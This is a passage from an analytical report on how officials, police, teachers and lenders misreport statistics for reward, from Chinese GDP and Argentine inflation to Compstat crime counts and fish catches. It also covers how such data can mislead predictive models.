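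The notice gives more detail about methods. In 2025, officials in parts of Zhangzhou and Nanping sent out "guidance figures" in envelopes, filled in firms' returns for them, and forged approval documents so that fake projects could enter the statistics. The national statistics bureau told the two cities that it had found fraud in three of their districts and counties. The cities still rated all three "excellent" for 2025, so the officials involved saw false reporting rewarded despite the campaign's threats.

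Zhang (2026), in *人民锐评：严查假数字背后的“假整改”*, a commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily, recounts a subtler method described in an April notice about the city of Nanjing. Departments there graded districts on foreign trade without verifying the data, and some districts "bought" export figures from elsewhere. The exports may have been real. If the places that sold the figures stopped counting those exports, the national total would still be correct, even though the ranking of districts would be wrong.

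Wei (2026) reports in *Just how far are China's local officials going* that officials in Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, inflated revenue for 2024 by 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million). They put a price on 15 plots of land that the city had already allocated to state-owned companies for free. The companies paid, and the finance department booked the money as revenue and then returned it as "compensation". One plot went through this cycle as many as 18 times. An auditor who matched the revenue to bank statements would have found every payment.

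According to China Information News (2026), China's national statistics bureau sent out 12 inspection teams in May 2026, seven to regional authorities and five to national agencies. The regions on the list included Guangdong, whose growth figures look sound on the tax method, but not Fujian.

### Vaccinations and pupils in Africa

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The political economy of bad data*, compared what ministries in several African countries reported with what families told survey teams. They found that official figures systematically exaggerate progress, and they traced the exaggeration to two groups of people.

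Governments misreported vaccination rates to foreign donors under results-based aid schemes, which paid them more for higher reported rates. The vaccine alliance Gavi, for example, paid $20 for each additional child that a country reported as having completed the course of a standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In primary schooling, governments were themselves misled. Official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates after a government grant for each pupil replaced fees from parents, which meant that schools could get more money by adding names to the register.

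Whether a ministry gains or loses from inflated figures determines whether it can be trusted to check them. An education ministry that overpays for pupils who don't exist loses money, so it has a reason to verify enrolment. A health ministry that profits from reports of vaccinations that never happened has no such reason to check, so the donor has to pay for an independent survey.

Household surveys contain errors too. Parents forget injections or lose vaccination cards, and a ministry that divides by an outdated population count will unintentionally report the wrong rate. A change in the gap between reported and surveyed coverage after a reward arrives is therefore better evidence of distortion than the gap itself. Suppose a ministry reports 80% coverage when a survey finds 70%. After a donor starts paying, the ministry reports 90% and the survey finds 72%. The gap has grown from 10 points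 to 18. If the ordinary errors stayed the same, the reward accounts for the extra 8 points, and the ministry has reported a true gain of 2 points as a gain of 10.

In The Lancet, Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) estimated from surveys that about 7 million additional children had been vaccinated in the countries paid by the Gavi scheme. The official reports implied about 14 million.

### Crime counts in America and England

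New York's police introduced Compstat in 1994, a management system in which commanders have to explain their area's crime figures at regular, often combative meetings. Many American departments have copied it. Most manipulation under such a system leaves no trace in national data, because a robbery that an officer records as a theft looks like any other theft.

Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, found an exception for rape. Police can declare a reported crime "unfounded", meaning they concluded it never happened, and the FBI collects counts of these decisions. An officer would struggle to justify doing this often for most crimes, but the common but mistaken belief that many rape reports are invented provides an excuse.

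Eckhouse collected the dates when large American cities adopted Compstat and compared each department with itself before and after, allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. The full sample covers 47 departments from 1990 to 2013, though some supplied no data on unfounded reports. After adoption, the share of rapes declared unfounded rose by about 1.9 percentage points. The average share was 6.8%, so police would dismiss about 87 of every 1,000 reported rapes instead of 68, a relative increase of 28%. If the extra 19 were all wrongly dismissed, they would make up about 22% of dismissals, in addition to any reports that police were already wrongly dismissing.

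Better record-keeping might also raise the number of reports ruled unfounded, so Eckhouse repeated the test on murders and car thefts, where police lack the same excuse to dismiss reports. The share ruled unfounded did not change by a statistically significant amount for either crime. This supports the manipulation explanation, but less strongly than Eckhouse suggests. Eckhouse describes these estimates as an order of magnitude smaller than the one for rape, but in the published results the share rises by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for car thefts and falls by 0.6 to 0.7 for murders, compared with a rise of 1.6 to 2.0 for rape. A city might also have changed something else in the same year, such as how its detectives handle sexual offences.

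The figure is probably a lower bound on total manipulation, since it covers only one way of hiding one crime. Journalists have documented other methods. The Los Angeles police misclassified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor incidents, and Chicago officers filed suspicious deaths as "noncriminal death investigations", which kept them out of the murder rate.

Compstat also changed what police did. Outside New York, arrests for minor offences rose by at least 3,500 per city each year, about 12% of the typical number. These arrests really took place, so they are genuine modification, not misreporting. Eckhouse explains both effects with a small model. An officer can pursue a long investigation, which succeeds with probability *p*, or do something with a guaranteed result. A supervisor checks with probability *m* and imposes a penalty *z* on anyone with nothing to show. If the investigation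 is worth *y* on average without monitoring, it is worth

*y* − (1 − *p*)*mz*

with it, while the value of the guaranteed work stays the same. Say the investigation is worth 10 and succeeds 40% of the time, a quick drug arrest is worth 8, and the penalty is 5. Without monitoring, the officer investigates. With a check every time, the investigation is worth 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7, and the officer makes the drug arrest. Altering a record also brings a quick and certain result, so monitoring encourages that as well. The officers in this model needn't be lazy or dishonest to begin with.

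Serious crime did not fall after departments adopted Compstat. The share of serious crimes that police counted as solved rose, but for rape, more than half of the improvement came from police classifying more reports as unfounded.

For *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary measured under-recording in England and Wales directly, by tracing reports from the public through police systems to check whether police had recorded a crime. It estimated that police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. The inspection covered every regional force, so a few notorious ones can't explain the result. But it didn't isolate misreporting for reward, because officers also leave crimes out due to poor training, weak supervision and heavy workloads.

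Recording then improved, and by the early 2020s the inspectors estimated that forces recorded about 92% of reported crimes, up from about 80%. If the public reports 1,000 crimes every year, the recorded number still rises from about 800 to 920, and a model trained on the whole period will wrongly show a 15% rise in crime.

### Air monitors and test papers

Chinese officials have also been held accountable for air quality. Wallace recounts that in October 2011 the American embassy's monitor in Beijing gave a reading "beyond index" when the city officially described the air as "slightly polluted". The two sides were measuring particles of different sizes, and the authorities had moved monitoring sites to suburbs with cleaner air, so each official reading could have been accurate for the air around the monitor.

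Better evidence comes from the automation of the monitors, which sent readings straight to the central government. Cities automated on different dates, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used this variation in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* Installing a new monitor doesn't make a city's air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that earlier reports were false. Reported concentrations of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, which means the earlier reports had left out about 26% of the pollution that the new monitors found.

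The jump in readings was larger in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. New instruments can read higher than old ones for purely technical reasons, but that difference should be much the same everywhere. Heavier hiding where the problem is worse also does the most harm to a ranking, as the police example with two areas showed.

Teachers have altered records too. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, studied elementary schools in Chicago, where test results could have consequences for staff. They looked for classes whose scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained suspicious runs of identical answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year. When the city retested some of the suspect classes under supervision, their gains largely disappeared, while comparison classes kept theirs.

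### Targets, checkers and easy records

Rewards affect how much people misreport. In Chicago, cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. But the Chinese provinces all worked under much the same promotion system, and some exaggerated a great deal while others hardly exaggerated at all. A target alone therefore predicts little about how large the distortion will be in a particular place.

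Who checks the figures seems to matter at least as much. Zhangzhou and Nanping gave top ratings to places where the national bureau had found fraud, presumably because a city looks better when its districts do. The same problem arises wherever a supervisor's reputation depends on a subordinate's figures. The pollution readings changed when local staff lost control of them, although officials still had strong reasons to want low readings.

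How easily a figure can be altered explains much of the rest. Chinese investment figures, which local officials could write themselves, were the least accurate, followed by industrial output and then consumption. Tax revenue is harder to fake, but only if the person reporting it has to pay for the exaggeration. During the Great Leap Forward, around 1960, Chinese officials won praise for exaggerating grain harvests, while farmers went hungry because the state took its share of the reported harvest. Wallace counts this over-reporting among the causes of a famine that killed about 30 million people. In Nanning, the companies could afford to make fictitious payments because they got the money back.

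Scandals exaggerate the extent of misreporting. Chinese authorities chose Changtai as a warning to others, so its 28.28% figure isn't representative of Chinese districts. If overstatement ranged evenly from 0 to 30% across a hundred districts and inspectors publicised the worst three, readers would see figures near 30% when the average was 15%. Studies of whole populations usually find less distortion: about 1 point a year in China's national growth for 2012–16, an extra 19 in every 1,000 rape reports, and about one Chicago classroom in twenty. Researchers also tend to study subjects where they already suspect cheating and have a second measure to prove it.

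There is also a downward bias, because these methods detect only misreporting that leaves a trace. Eckhouse could not count robberies that officers had reclassified as thefts, and Jacob and Levitt's method would have missed a teacher who changed a few scattered answers. The large English figure came from inspectors who went back to what victims had originally told the police. The size of the two biases is unknown, so none of these percentages can serve as a default correction for an unchecked dataset.

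## How far are national statistics distorted, and do independent offices prevent it?

Statisticians in Beijing can correct some of the false growth that Chinese provinces report, because they outrank the provinces and have other records. Few bodies have such authority over a national government. The government funds the office that measures its performance, and often nobody else holds the underlying data. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that no government controls.

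### Night lights and reported growth

People use more electric light as they produce and earn more, and governments cannot edit the satellite images that record it. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared satellite readings of night-time brightness from 1992 to 2013 with the GDP that 184 countries reported. Martinez used political freedom scores from Freedom House, an American organisation, to distinguish democracies from autocracies.

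Countries use light very differently, so brightness alone is a poor guide to income. Martinez instead measured how much a country's reported GDP rises when its lights brighten. If true economic growth *g* equals *βl* on average, where *l* is growth in light, then honest reports have a slope of *β* against light. If a government multiplies its true growth by 1 + *σ*, its reports have a slope of (1 + *σ*)*β*. Dividing the autocracies' slope by the democracies' slope leaves 1 + *σ*.

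The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) described an early version of the results, in which 10% more light was associated with 2.4% more GDP in the freest countries and 2.9 to 3.4% more in the least free. This implies a *σ* between 0.21 and 0.42. The published estimate is about 0.35. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, an autocracy that grows by 2% therefore reports 2.7%. A government that did this every year from 1992 to 2013 would overstate its final GDP by about 15%. The estimate also assumes that democracies report growth accurately. If they overstate it by 10%, autocracies overstate it by nearly 50%.

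A steeper slope could have causes other than misreporting, such as street lighting or the mix of industries, but these don't change because an election is near. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), the working paper behind the article, the gap between autocracies and democracies is wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. A government may gain from looking poor while aid depends on it, but not once the country is too rich to qualify. Martinez also found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification could not explain the gap.

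Flaws in the satellite data could also bias the comparison. The satellites recorded brightness on a scale from 0 to 63, so a city centre already at 63 can't register any more growth. This probably hides more growth in rich democracies, which would make the measured gap too small. Random noise in the readings could make it too large, because noise flattens a slope most where true growth varies little. As a made-up example, if noise accounted for 40% of the variation in light growth in democracies and 20% in autocracies, the slopes would shrink to 60% and 80% of their true size. Autocracies would then seem to overstate growth by a third even if every government reported honestly. However, noise would not explain why the gap widens before elections.

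In *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) object to comparing slopes across countries, because latitude, cloud, tree cover and habits of using electricity all affect the link between light and GDP. They gave each country its own slope and got much smaller estimates of manipulation. But a regime that exaggerates by a third every year also has a steeper slope, so their method mistakes the exaggeration for a national trait and misses any lie that a government tells consistently. Martinez's approach risks the opposite error of counting real differences between countries as lies. The true figure may well be between the two estimates.

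None of this justifies cutting a particular autocracy's reported growth by a quarter. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) cites work by Clark and colleagues suggesting that China's national figures may even understate growth when compared with night lights. For countries with poor accounts, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, recommend giving official growth and growth predicted from lights roughly equal weight. If true growth is 4%, the government reports 5.4% and the lights predict 4%, the average is 4.7%, so half of a deliberate exaggeration remains.

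### Four ways to improve a figure

Night lights can reveal a gap, but not how a government produced it. Aragão and Linsi studied three scandals using several hundred documents and almost a dozen interviews, including some with former finance ministers of Greece and Brazil. They distinguish four methods governments use to produce such gaps.

| Method | What the government does | Is the figure false? | Example |
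|---|---|---|---|
| Outright manipulation | Has statisticians publish a number they know to be wrong | Yes | Argentina's later inflation figures |
| Guesstimating | Picks a convenient guess when nobody knows the answer | Probably, but nobody can say by how much | Greece's deficit |
| Leeway in method | Chooses an acceptable method that gives a better result | No, though another method gives a different figure | Brazil's attempt to redefine its debt |
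| Indirect means | Changes the payments or prices that the figure measures | No | Brazil's late payments to public banks |

Argentina's government used increasingly blunt methods to distort its consumer price index. By 2007, 39% of its public debt was tied to the index, so lower official inflation meant lower interest payments. In May 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, pushed the statisticians to tell him which shops and products they priced, presumably so he could pressure the shopkeepers. They refused. In January 2007 the government replaced the head of the index with a loyalist. The new team switched to a kind of health insurance whose price varied less, took hotel prices from a government tourism office, and dropped foods with "abnormal" price changes. When this didn't lower official inflation enough, they discarded every price that had risen by more than 15% and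 mostly used prices that officials had agreed with trade associations.

A rule like that can make the index move the wrong way. If eight of ten equally weighted products rise by 10% and two rise by 40%, true inflation is 16%. If officials replace the two large increases with 5%, they publish 9%. If five products rise by 40% instead of two, true inflation climbs to 25%, but replacing all five increases with 5% lowers the published rate to 7.5%. The official index can be checked against those of the provincial authorities in Rosario and Santa Fe, which tracked it closely until 2007, when the official index began to fall behind. According to Chan and colleagues, the official rate was around 10% in 2011, while independent sources put inflation at 25% or more.

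Brazil's government tried two gentler methods. It asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to adopt the Brazilian central bank's definition of public debt, which put debt at 58.7% of GDP for 2012, compared with 68% under the IMF's definition. The IMF acknowledged the argument but kept its own definition. The government also had public banks pay out benefits and subsidies, then delayed repaying them. Its deficit statistics counted only cash that had left the treasury, so they omitted this spending. The payments really were late, so this was genuine modification. The amount owed peaked below 0.8% of GDP, but Congress used the delays as grounds to impeach President Dilma Rousseff in 2016.

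Greece is the most famous case, but it is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. The estimate of its 2009 deficit rose from 2% of GDP to 6%, 12.7%, 13.6% and finally 15.4%. The 2% figure was a forecast from December 2008, before the recession caused most of the fall in tax revenue. By some estimates, lost revenue explains up to half of the increase. Greek officials probably knew that their forecasts were optimistic, but Aragão and Linsi doubt that they knew the true deficit. Even the auditors from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, kept revising their estimates for earlier years.

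### What the grey area does to a model

In 2012, Brazil's public debt was above 60% of GDP by the IMF's definition but not by the Brazilian central bank's. A developer who wants to flag countries above that threshold couldn't settle Brazil's label by having an auditor check the accounts, because both figures are correct. Accepted methods can differ much more widely. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation that puts one category of foreign investment in Denmark anywhere from 22 to 156% of GDP, depending on the method.

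A change in how a country measures something can look like a real change, as when better crime recording looks like a rise in crime. If a government adopts a definition that lowers its reported debt by nine points, a model may attribute the drop to whatever policy began that year. The developer needs figures under both definitions for some overlapping years, or at least the date of the change.

It also matters when a figure was released. A model trained on Greece's final figure of 15.4% learned from a number that didn't exist in 2009, and it will perform worse when a user gives it first estimates. First estimates differ from revised figures by more than noise. Kerner and colleagues found that low-income countries' first figures for national income show more signs of manipulation than the later revisions. A model trained on revised figures is therefore exposed to misreporting again when it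 forecasts from first releases.

### Does independence help?

Turkey's president dismissed the head of the statistics office in 2022 after a report of high inflation, according to Developing Economics' *The data war comes home* (2025). The same year, a group of researchers put inflation at 160% when the official rate was 79%. The dismissal is evidence of pressure, but only the gap between the two rates is evidence that the official figure was distorted, and that depends on the researchers' method being sound.

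The Turkish comparison comes from *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (Briviba, Frey and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether institutions restrain governments. The paper used night lights to predict the GDP of 195 countries for 2013 to 2019 and treated the gap between reported and predicted GDP as possible manipulation. Among countries that reported more than predicted, the excess was smaller in democracies and in economies open to trade, and larger where regional governments had more power. Neither press freedom nor the independence of the statistical office made a clear difference, although Frey (2021), in *Governments Manipulate Data*, had recommended independent offices as a remedy.

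That null result is weak evidence that independence doesn't reduce misreporting. Briviba and colleagues had independence scores only for African countries, and they doubted the scores' reliability. A bigger problem is that most of the variation in their gaps between reported GDP and the GDP predicted from lights must come from how countries use light, which would hide an effect of a few per cent. The gaps run from about −3.5 to 3 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 3 means that a country reports about 20 times the GDP its lights predict, and no government exaggerates that much. When they measured brightness differently, African countries with more independent offices did under-report less, but a single significant result among many tests doesn't establish much either.

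Argentina's statisticians held out against the government for eight months, helped by a law that let them keep the shops' identities secret and by a system that cross-checked every entry. Their resistance failed when the government replaced their director. Some of the people it pushed out then published their own price indexes, and the authorities fined them more than $125,000, according to *Can We Trust Government Statistics Under Trump?*, an opinion essay in Liberal Currents. In Greece, the chief statistician, Andreas Georgiou, revised the deficit upwards and then spent more than a decade fighting legal cases over it. A statistician who can expect such legal cases has a strong reason to prefer the lower number, even if the law protects the office's independence.

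Outside review has a mixed record too. Eurostat had been raising problems with Greece's military spending and social security accounts since at least 1994. Its 2004 audit raised the reported 2003 deficit from 1.7% to 4.6% of GDP, but another audit about five years later found that the figures were still unreliable. The IMF's refusal to change Brazil's debt figure worked better, because investors already used the IMF's number. The IMF censured Argentina only in 2013, six years after the manipulation began.

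The public may be the quickest to react. Governments that fake their statistics "may not always get away with fooling the public", according to UCLA Anderson Review. The economists Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia studied how Argentine households used the false inflation figures. In Liberal Currents' summary, households raised their expectations when official inflation rose, but didn't lower them when it fell. This was sensible, since a government that wants inflation to look low has no reason to invent a rise.

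Growth figures may be easier to fake convincingly than inflation figures, because people can check inflation against the prices they see every week but can't observe GDP directly. Chan and colleagues found that in democracies, overstating growth by 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people intending to vote for the government. Some of the apparent overstatement could be real growth that satellites missed, which voters would also reward. Either way, a model trained only on the official figures can't discount them as the Argentine households did.

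### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes America's employment and inflation figures. That day's report had shown weak hiring in July and sharply reduced the estimates for May and June. Trump wrote that McEntarfer had "faked" job numbers before the 2024 election to help his opponent, and that the new numbers were "rigged" against Republicans. He noted that the bureau had earlier overstated job growth by about 818,000, and then by another 112,000. His labor secretary repeated the accusation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*.

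The revisions were large, but economists defended them as normal, and a revision doesn't show that anyone falsified the first estimate. Brett Matsumoto, the BLS economist whom Trump later chose to run the bureau, told senators that fewer businesses and households are answering its surveys and that this may already be affecting revisions. Commentators cited in the encyclopedia article *Erika McEntarfer* noted that the commissioner has no access to the systems that collect the data and couldn't alter the results without many people knowing.

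*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the administration had still presented no evidence of manipulation. Erica Groshen is a former head of the bureau and hardly neutral, but Reuters reached the same conclusion in August. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) also found no sign that the figures had become more flattering since McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau reported job losses in several months, and hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to the dismissal. This doesn't prove the figures are honest, since a manipulated series can also show losses, only smaller ones, but it counts against the fear that the bureau would now publish whatever the president wanted.

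The figures have also got worse through missing data and noise, which are different problems for a model from misreporting. A 43-day government shutdown prevented the bureau from publishing an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. Short of money, the bureau also cut the sample of prices behind the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026.

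Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of the lost trust. They compared a policy uncertainty index based on counts of newspaper articles in the weeks before and after the dismissal, and estimated that the increase implied about $20 billion in lost output. However, the weak jobs report came out on the same day as the dismissal and could have raised uncertainty by itself.

### The Census Bureau's count of noncitizen voters

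The dispute over the Census Bureau is different because outsiders are questioning a specific number. The Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), posted on 18 August, reported that more than 24,000 noncitizens voted in 2020. The Bureau matched voters in a commercial file to federal records and counted a voter as a noncitizen if an immigration, visa or similar record showed noncitizen status and nothing showed citizenship by election day.

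As safeguards, the analysts used only high-confidence matches, removed about 63,800 people who had become citizens before the election, and cleared anyone with an undated sign of citizenship. Trump said the result "proves" that 24,000 noncitizens voted illegally and that the number would "explode" once the bureau had checked the remaining 32 million voters. At the rate found so far, those voters would add about 6,000, although people who are hard to match may differ from the rest.

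Critics object mainly that the bureau gave no error rate. It matched more than 128 million voters to citizens, so the count of 24,000 is about one for every 5,300 of those matches. If two in every 10,000 citizens were wrongly matched to a noncitizen with a similar name and birth date, or had naturalisation papers missing from the files, errors could account for the whole count. *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting on noncitizen voting* (Wang, Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026) quotes experts who raise both possibilities. The American Statistical Association (2026) called on the bureau to withdraw the document, citing the bureau's own standards, which require measures of uncertainty and enough documentation to replicate the work.

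There is also evidence of political involvement. A bureau employee told Wang and colleagues that career staff hadn't done the analysis, and that the team that did it included people affiliated with a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, then removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The new version is dated 19 August, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The department and the bureau didn't respond to NPR's questions.

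This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't show that the number is false. A comparison with state records might show that it is. The bureau counted 400 noncitizen voters in Georgia in 2020, whereas a 2024 state audit found fewer than a dozen noncitizens who had ever voted there. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, has asked the bureau to identify the 400 so that his office can investigate them. A 1954 law restricts the bureau's data to statistical uses and may prevent the bureau from identifying them.

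## Have models in use been misled by misreported data?

To show that misreported data has misled a model in use, a researcher needs evidence that reporters misreported for gain, that developers fitted the model to those reports, and that its predictions got worse as a result. The best-known cases all lack evidence of at least one of these.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use past police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that developed or used such systems around the time that investigators or courts were dealing with corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing there. In nine, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the system. In the other four, the public evidence didn't settle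 whether such records were available.

An overlap of this kind shows that bad records could have reached a model, but not that they did or that they changed its forecasts. The Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. When this came to light in 2015, the department was already working with PredPol, a company whose system used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Wrong crime types in any records the system used would have directly entered its forecasts, but Richardson and colleagues found no evidence to confirm whether it used the misclassified ones.

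Even if it did, the ranking of districts could have changed only if officers misrecorded a larger share of assaults in some districts than in others. The department could measure the effect by correcting the 14,000 records, refitting the model and counting how many patrols it would have sent elsewhere.

Richardson and colleagues also use "dirty data" to cover much more than misreporting, including planted evidence and arrests that result from racial bias. Their strongest link between such data and a model comes from Chicago, where police used a list that scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. The version made public in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and most of the variables behind the scores came from arrest records. The American Civil Liberties Union had found that many of the department's street stops were unlawful and fell disproportionately on Black residents. A record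 of an unjustified arrest can be accurate and still give a false picture of who is dangerous, so deleting false entries wouldn't fix the problem. The RAND Corporation found that an early version of the list did not reduce gun violence, but most officers had received no guidance on using it, so this result is weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

New York's police department is a closer match. More than a hundred retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure to cut crime every year had led some commanders to manipulate the figures, and an independent audit of Compstat later confirmed the practice. In 2015 the department hired the company Azavea to provide a forecasting system that would use the department's historical crime records. The department therefore had both commanders who misreported for reward and a model meant to learn from its records, but Richardson and colleagues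 had no measurement of how far the forecasts went wrong.

The companies' safeguards mostly address biased enforcement rather than the downgrading of crimes. PredPol left out drug offences and traffic citations because officers have so much discretion over them. This helps keep biased enforcement from overstating crime in some neighbourhoods, but it does not correct the undercount that results when assaults and burglaries are downgraded.

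Later research hasn't filled the gap. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) adjusts crime forecasts for missing reports, but does not distinguish crimes that victims never report from reports that police never record, because local forces almost never provide the information needed to separate them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reporting profile differs from that of similar areas, and warns that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues assumed that officers who visit a neighbourhood discover crime at its true rate, so the feedback loop they describe would arise even if every record were honest. The Bogotá simulation measured forecast errors, but not errors caused by a reward.

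### Mortgages

Statistical models badly underestimated how many American borrowers would default in the subprime mortgage crisis of the late 2000s. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) attribute part of the error to a change in lenders' incentives.

Their explanation depends on the difference between *hard* and *soft* information. A third party can verify hard information, such as a credit score. Soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that an applicant is about to lose their job, takes time to collect. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to collect soft information, because it bears the losses. In the 2000s, lenders increasingly sold their subprime loans to investors, a practice known as securitization. Investors couldn't verify soft information, so they priced loans on hard information alone, and lenders had little reason to keep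 collecting soft information.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of defaulting and the other twenty have a 40% chance. A careful interview would reveal who the twenty are. A lender that keeps its loans turns the twenty away, and 5% of its borrowers default. A lender that sells its loans accepts everyone, and 12% default. A model fitted to the first lender's records will predict 5% for the second lender's borrowers, even though every credit score in both sets of records is correct.

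Rajan and colleagues tested this on subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. In 1997, a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped taking much else into account. The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common, and used it to predict whether later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The errors grew as securitization spread, and were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information is most useful. When the researchers instead used the earliest loans to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before lenders' incentives had changed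 much, the average error was close to zero.

Falling house prices also caused defaults, especially on loans from 2005 and 2006. Rajan and colleagues therefore refitted the model every year and gave it the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no real forecaster would have known. About half of the error remained.

The main reason to doubt their explanation is that default models kept failing after securitization of this kind had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied millions of mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016. Both standard regressions and machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data, including loans made after 2008. They argue that the link between what a lender knows about a borrower and what later happens to the borrower changes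 with the economy. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the regressions more stable, but hardly helped the machine-learning method they tried. These results make the size of the incentive effect uncertain, but they don't rule it out, since a changing economy doesn't obviously explain why the errors in the earlier study were concentrated where soft information matters most.

This mechanism doesn't require anyone to lie, so it is a case of Goodhart's law without misreporting. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) say lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics investors could see, even when other characteristics indicated a worse borrower. An auditor who checked the characteristics investors saw would have found them correct.

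Some borrowers might also overstate their income, or claim that they will live in a house they intend to rent out. Such misreporting for reward could produce some of the same pattern. From 2003 onwards, the model's errors were larger for loans with little documentation, where a false income is easiest to hide. Appraisers can inflate home values too. A $190,000 loan on a $200,000 house is 95% of its value, but if the appraiser values the house at $220,000, the model uses a figure of 86% and underestimates the risk. A lender that has stopped looking for soft information won't notice the inflated value. Rajan and colleagues did not estimate how much of the error came from false records and how much from lost screening.

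### Fish catches

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization compiles world fish catch figures largely from governments' reports. By the late 1990s China was reporting more than 15 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of the world total. Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* describes how the marine scientists Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly tested these figures in 2001. They divided the ocean into cells half a degree wide and fitted an equation to predict each cell's catch from conditions such as depth, surface temperature and plant growth. The equation gave reasonable results for most of the world but not for China's coast. According to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*, it predicted a Chinese catch of 5.5 million tonnes in 1999, while China reported 10.1 million. Watson and Pauly suspected that officials had inflated the numbers because their promotions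 depended partly on rising output.

The reported world total had been roughly flat since the late 1980s. With the lower, corrected Chinese figures, it fell by 360,000 tons a year from 1988, according to the Earth Policy Institute's (2002) summary of the finding. Without the Peruvian anchoveta, whose numbers swing with El Niño, it fell by 660,000 tons a year.

The misleading trend was a sum of national reports rather than the output of a trained model, but anyone who extrapolated it would have expected too many fish. FAO disputed that it had misled anyone about the state of fish stocks. In *Fishery Statistics*, it accepted that China's figures were probably too high, but said it judged stocks mainly from direct assessments of fish populations. It also objected to leaving out the anchoveta, whose catch nobody doubted. But FAO's own figures show how much the world trend depended on China. The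 supply of sea-caught food fish per person had been stable since the mid-1970s with China included, but fell from 11.8 kg in 1986 to 9.3 kg in 1999 without it.

Later researchers questioned whether China had exaggerated as much as Watson and Pauly thought. Szuwalski, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Marine seafood production via intense exploitation and cultivation in China*, point out that the equation did not include the amount of fishing. China has the world's most powerful fishing fleet, so its boats may really have caught unusually large amounts. Heavy fishing also removes large predators, which lets smaller fish multiply. *High fishery catches through trophic cascades in China* uses an ecosystem model to argue that this could explain the high catches in the East China Sea.

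China's own revision suggests that the exaggeration was real but smaller than Watson and Pauly estimated. After an agricultural census in 2006, the government cut its estimate of the marine catch by 13.3%, according to FAO's *Trends in fisheries and aquaculture*. Watson and Pauly's estimate for 1999 implies a cut of about 46%. The two figures are for different years, and the government's revision of its own data is not an independent check. FAO expected the revised data to show a decline in the world's marine catch. But a summary of FAO's latest figures by the fisheries certifier MSC, *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026), describes the total wild catch as largely stable, at 86 to 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s.

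Omitted catches may distort the world figure more than inflated ones. Pauly and Zeller, in *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, tried to count catches from every kind of fishing, including fish that crews throw back. They estimate that the catch peaked at 130 million tonnes and then fell much faster than the official figures. FAO's data for 1996 show 86 million tonnes. The error in China's reported catches may also have changed direction. *Species traits determined different responses to “zero-growth” policy in China’s marine fisheries* reports frequent exaggeration by local governments before the 2000s and possible under-reporting since then, perhaps because of unlicensed boats. If so, a correction estimated from 1990s data would make recent figures less accurate.

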